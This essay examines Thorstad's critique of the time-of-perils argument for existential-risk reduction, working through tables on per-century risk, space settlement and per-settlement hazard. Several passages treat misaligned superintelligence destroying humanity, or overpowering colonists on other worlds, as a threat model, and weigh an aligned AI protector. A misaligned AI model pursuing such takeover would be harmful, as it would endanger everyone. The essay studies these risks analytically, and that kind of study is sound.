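The value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth fifty, so each is worth half a century. Removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

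Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost just for the people alive today, but he disputes that it has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. He argues that a high risk in later centuries leaves less of a future to save, so people who think the risk is high should find the claim of astronomical value less convincing, although they usually find it more convincing.

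The claim could still be true if the risk is high only for a while. The table shows some of Thorstad's results for a risk of 20% per century that falls permanently to a lower level. It gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the value of the present century.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
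|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but can expect a long and happy life afterwards. That person should spend heavily on surviving until Monday. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

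### Why settling space might not end the perils

Thorstad considers several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Humanity might become wiser, or richer societies might spend more on safety, but he doubts either would lower the risk nearly enough. He has similar doubts about space settlement. It would protect people from natural disasters, but Ord puts that risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000. Removing both would lower Ord's total risk from 1 in 6, or 16.7%, to about 16.6%.

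Most of the remaining risk comes from engineered diseases, unforeseen technologies and misaligned AI, with AI alone posing a risk of about 10% this century. If settlement removed every other danger but the 10% risk from AI recurred each century, humanity could expect to survive only nine more centuries.

Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence in control of all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He accepts that distance might eventually protect people who live around many stars, but that is many millennia away. In the forum version of his working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, he says the perils have to end within 10 to 20 centuries at most.

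His point about Mars is stronger than it may look, because the risk has to fall so far. If Martian settlers had a 90% chance of holding out against Earth's AI, and added no danger of their own, a 10% risk would fall to 1%. According to the table, that isn't nearly low enough. To get from 10% to 0.01%, the settlers would need a 99.9% chance of holding out.

Thorstad mentions only in a footnote, citing Deudney and Torres, that settlement might increase existential risk. His argument doesn't need this claim, since humanity would remain in danger even if settlement had no effect on the risk. He also sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, because he thinks it raises too many questions to answer in one paper.

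### A few survivors, or a small chance of safety

Matthew Rendall, who thinks some isolated settlements could survive a misaligned AI, replies that a long future needs only a minority of settlements to survive. He is right about the length of the future, but the future's value may also depend on how many people live in it. At a 0.01% risk of destruction per century, an isolated town of a million people could expect to last about 10,000 centuries. But the town has roughly one eight-thousandth of Earth's population, so in terms of lives, this is worth little more than one century of Earth as it is now. For the future to be astronomically valuable, the survivors would have to multiply and probably settle other worlds, where the danger from AI could start again.

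Rendall's second reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that nobody should be sure the risk will stay constant. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high, and at a tenth of that rate, humanity's chance of lasting that long is 37%. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, which is about 4,000 times the chance at the Stern Review's rate.

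The same reasoning applies to the time of perils. Rendall thinks it is reasonable to assign a 5% or 10% chance to something securing humanity's long-term survival. If there is a 5% chance that the perils end after two centuries, with a risk of 0.01% afterwards, and a 95% chance that they never end, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about as much as eight centuries like the present one. That is eighty times what it would be worth if the perils were certain to continue.

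Rendall also objects to treating AI as a constant risk, because the danger may largely disappear after the transition. He concedes that some risk might remain unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over its competitors.

### A time of perils for every settlement

If every settlement has its own AI transition, a civilisation that keeps founding settlements keeps facing the danger, even if each settlement faces it only once.

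If people start ten settlements each century, and each has a 1% chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence that destroys everyone, the total risk is 9.6% per century. Suppose that risk falls to 0.01% per century once people stop starting settlements. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 86 times as much as the present century if they stop after two centuries, 14 times as much if they stop after twenty, and 0.8 times as much if they stop after fifty.

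The essay *the discount rate is not zero* also argues for a lasting risk of catastrophe. In a discussion of it, one reader made a similar point about other technologies, suggesting that ten high-security biological laboratories might pose an acceptable risk when a hundred would not, and that a cold war among twenty rivals could need much heavier policing than one between two.

More settlements also mean more people and more value, which those figures leave out. Thorstad considers a civilisation whose value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread at a steady speed in all directions. At a risk of 0.02% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 75 billion times the value of the present century. But this assumes that the risk stays the same however far people spread.

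If each settlement adds its own risk, growth adds much less to the expected number of settlement-centuries. Without local failures, that number is about 1/*q* for a fixed number of settlements, where *q* is again each one's chance per century of starting a spreading failure. It is nearly the same if there is one settlement in the first century, eight in the second, 27 in the third and so on. If *q* is one in a million, the expected total is still close to a million settlement-centuries, because faster growth also brings the end sooner.

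A million settlement-centuries is still a lot to save. If the perils last two centuries, with a 20% risk in each, and a century in any settlement is worth as much as a century on Earth now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000 present centuries, whether humanity later has one settlement or several thousand. If the one-in-a-million risk applied to the whole civilisation rather than to each settlement, a thousand settlements would raise that value to 16 million. The argument from AI therefore removes most of the extra value people expect from settling space, but leaves a strong reason to reduce risk on Earth.

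The argument also makes permanent safety measures more attractive. Halving this century's 20% risk would raise the chance of surviving it from 80% to 90%, which adds an eighth to the expected value of the future. Halving *q* for every settlement forever would roughly double that value. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could still lower the risk millions of years from now, though AI overseers might be able to.

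### How fast each settlement's risk has to fall

For humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, *q* has to keep falling, and it has to fall fast enough to make up for the growing number of settlements. Let *n*₁ and *q*₁ be the number of settlements and the risk from each in the first century, *n*₂ and *q*₂ the same for the second, and so on. The accumulated hazard is the sum

*n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + *n*₃*q*₃ + …

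When this sum reaches *H*, the chance that no settlement has yet started a spreading failure is about *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is about 2.718. The chance is 37% when *H* is 1 and 5% when *H* is 3. The chance of survival falls towards zero if the sum grows without limit, but if the sum stays finite, humanity could last forever as far as spreading failures are concerned.

In the next table, there is one settlement in the first century, the number doubles every century, and *q* starts at one in a million.

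| Change in *q* each century | Accumulated hazard after 20 centuries | Accumulated hazard in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | no limit |
| Falls by half | 20 in a million | no limit |
| Falls by 60% | 4.9 in a million | 5 in a million |
| Falls by three quarters | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |

If *q* stays constant, the danger is easy to miss until very late, because the chance of having survived is still 97% after 15 centuries but drops to 35% after 20 and 1.5% after 22. If *q* halves each century, the total risk stays at one in a million per century, so disaster is still certain eventually, though it would take about a million centuries on average. Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if *q* falls faster than that.

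In his reply to Stone, Ord notes that even without new settlements, indefinite survival requires the total risk to fall by some constant fraction each century. With many settlements, he says, people have to divide the total risk they will accept by the number of settlements. If that total halves every century while the number of settlements doubles, the risk allowed for each settlement falls by three quarters every century, as in the last row of the table. By the twentieth century of expansion, each settlement could have only about a 1 in 275 quadrillion chance of starting a disaster. Ord calls this a huge challenge for a civilisation that adds billions of places within a few centuries.

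The number of settlements can't keep doubling forever, because settlers can't travel faster than light. If it grows with the cube of time instead, *q* can fall much more slowly, but it still has to fall slightly faster than the inverse fourth power of time. Between the hundredth century and the two-hundredth, *q* would have to become a little more than 16 times smaller, compared with more than 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller if the number of settlements kept doubling.

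For one-off AI transitions, the overall risk depends on the sum of *m*, the risk from each transition, over all settlements ever founded. If Earth's *m* is 10%, and each later settlement learns enough to halve the previous one's risk, the chance that every transition goes well stays above 81%, however many settlements follow. If *m* instead stops falling at some level above zero, each new settlement adds at least that much risk.

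### An AI that protects every settlement

Learning from earlier transitions is one way to lower *m*. The first aligned superintelligence might also protect everyone from later ones. Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-In*, takes this view in a comment on *the discount rate is not zero*. He thinks it quite likely that existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Space colonies would protect people from local disasters, and aligned AI would block misaligned AI and could enforce treaties for billions of years. The solar system could support trillions of AIs for every person alive today. If aligned AIs were already using its energy, a single rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered and have little energy left to grow.

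Another reader replied that attacks by misaligned AI could still pose a risk of 1% to 5% per century. A later comment in the same discussion put the remaining risk at about one in a million. That is also Ord's example value for *q*, but *q* applies to each settlement. If the figure covered all settlements together, a million settlements would last about a million times longer on average than if it applied to each one.

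*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) lists 18 premises behind the argument that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI would end the current dangerous period. One difficulty is that the AI would have to solve all the other existential risks and keep them solved indefinitely. Humanity could also survive this period and fail in a later one. Bernard thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability, perhaps below 1%.

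If all 18 premises were necessary and each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the whole case would have a 1.8% chance of being right. But Bernard says that some may not be necessary, and several are likely to be true or false together. Some premises are also about ethics, so the chance that AI could make humanity safe may be much higher than the chance that the whole case is right.

The argument that each settlement adds danger gives some support to the idea of an AI protector, because it assumes that a superintelligence could reach other worlds and overcome their defences. One of Thorstad's readers pointed out that an AI able to wipe out people on other planets could, if aligned, also greatly reduce existential risk, which would make the time of perils hypothesis true. Thorstad replied that he was leaving this question open, and that getting the claims about AI right was very important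 because so much might depend on them.

The ability to conquer a world doesn't guarantee the ability to defend one, especially if attackers have the advantage. The protector might therefore need an overseer in every settlement.

Even a small chance of such protection could account for most of the value of surviving this century. If a thousand protected settlements faced a total risk of one in a million per century, their expected future would be a billion settlement-centuries. Without protection, each settlement would add its own one-in-a-million risk, and the expected total would be about a million. A 1% chance of protection therefore contributes ten million settlement-centuries, about ten times as much as the other 99%. Bernard warns that some people will be unwilling to base their decisions on such small chances of enormous value.

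Jordan Stone considers AI alignment the most tractable problem to work on now, even though he worries more about other galactic dangers. He expects that any plan people make today for protecting a galaxy will be very bad, and that an aligned superintelligence would replace it. If that AI could protect every settlement and travelled with each new group of settlers, the time of perils would end with Earth's transition, and settling another world wouldn't start a new one.
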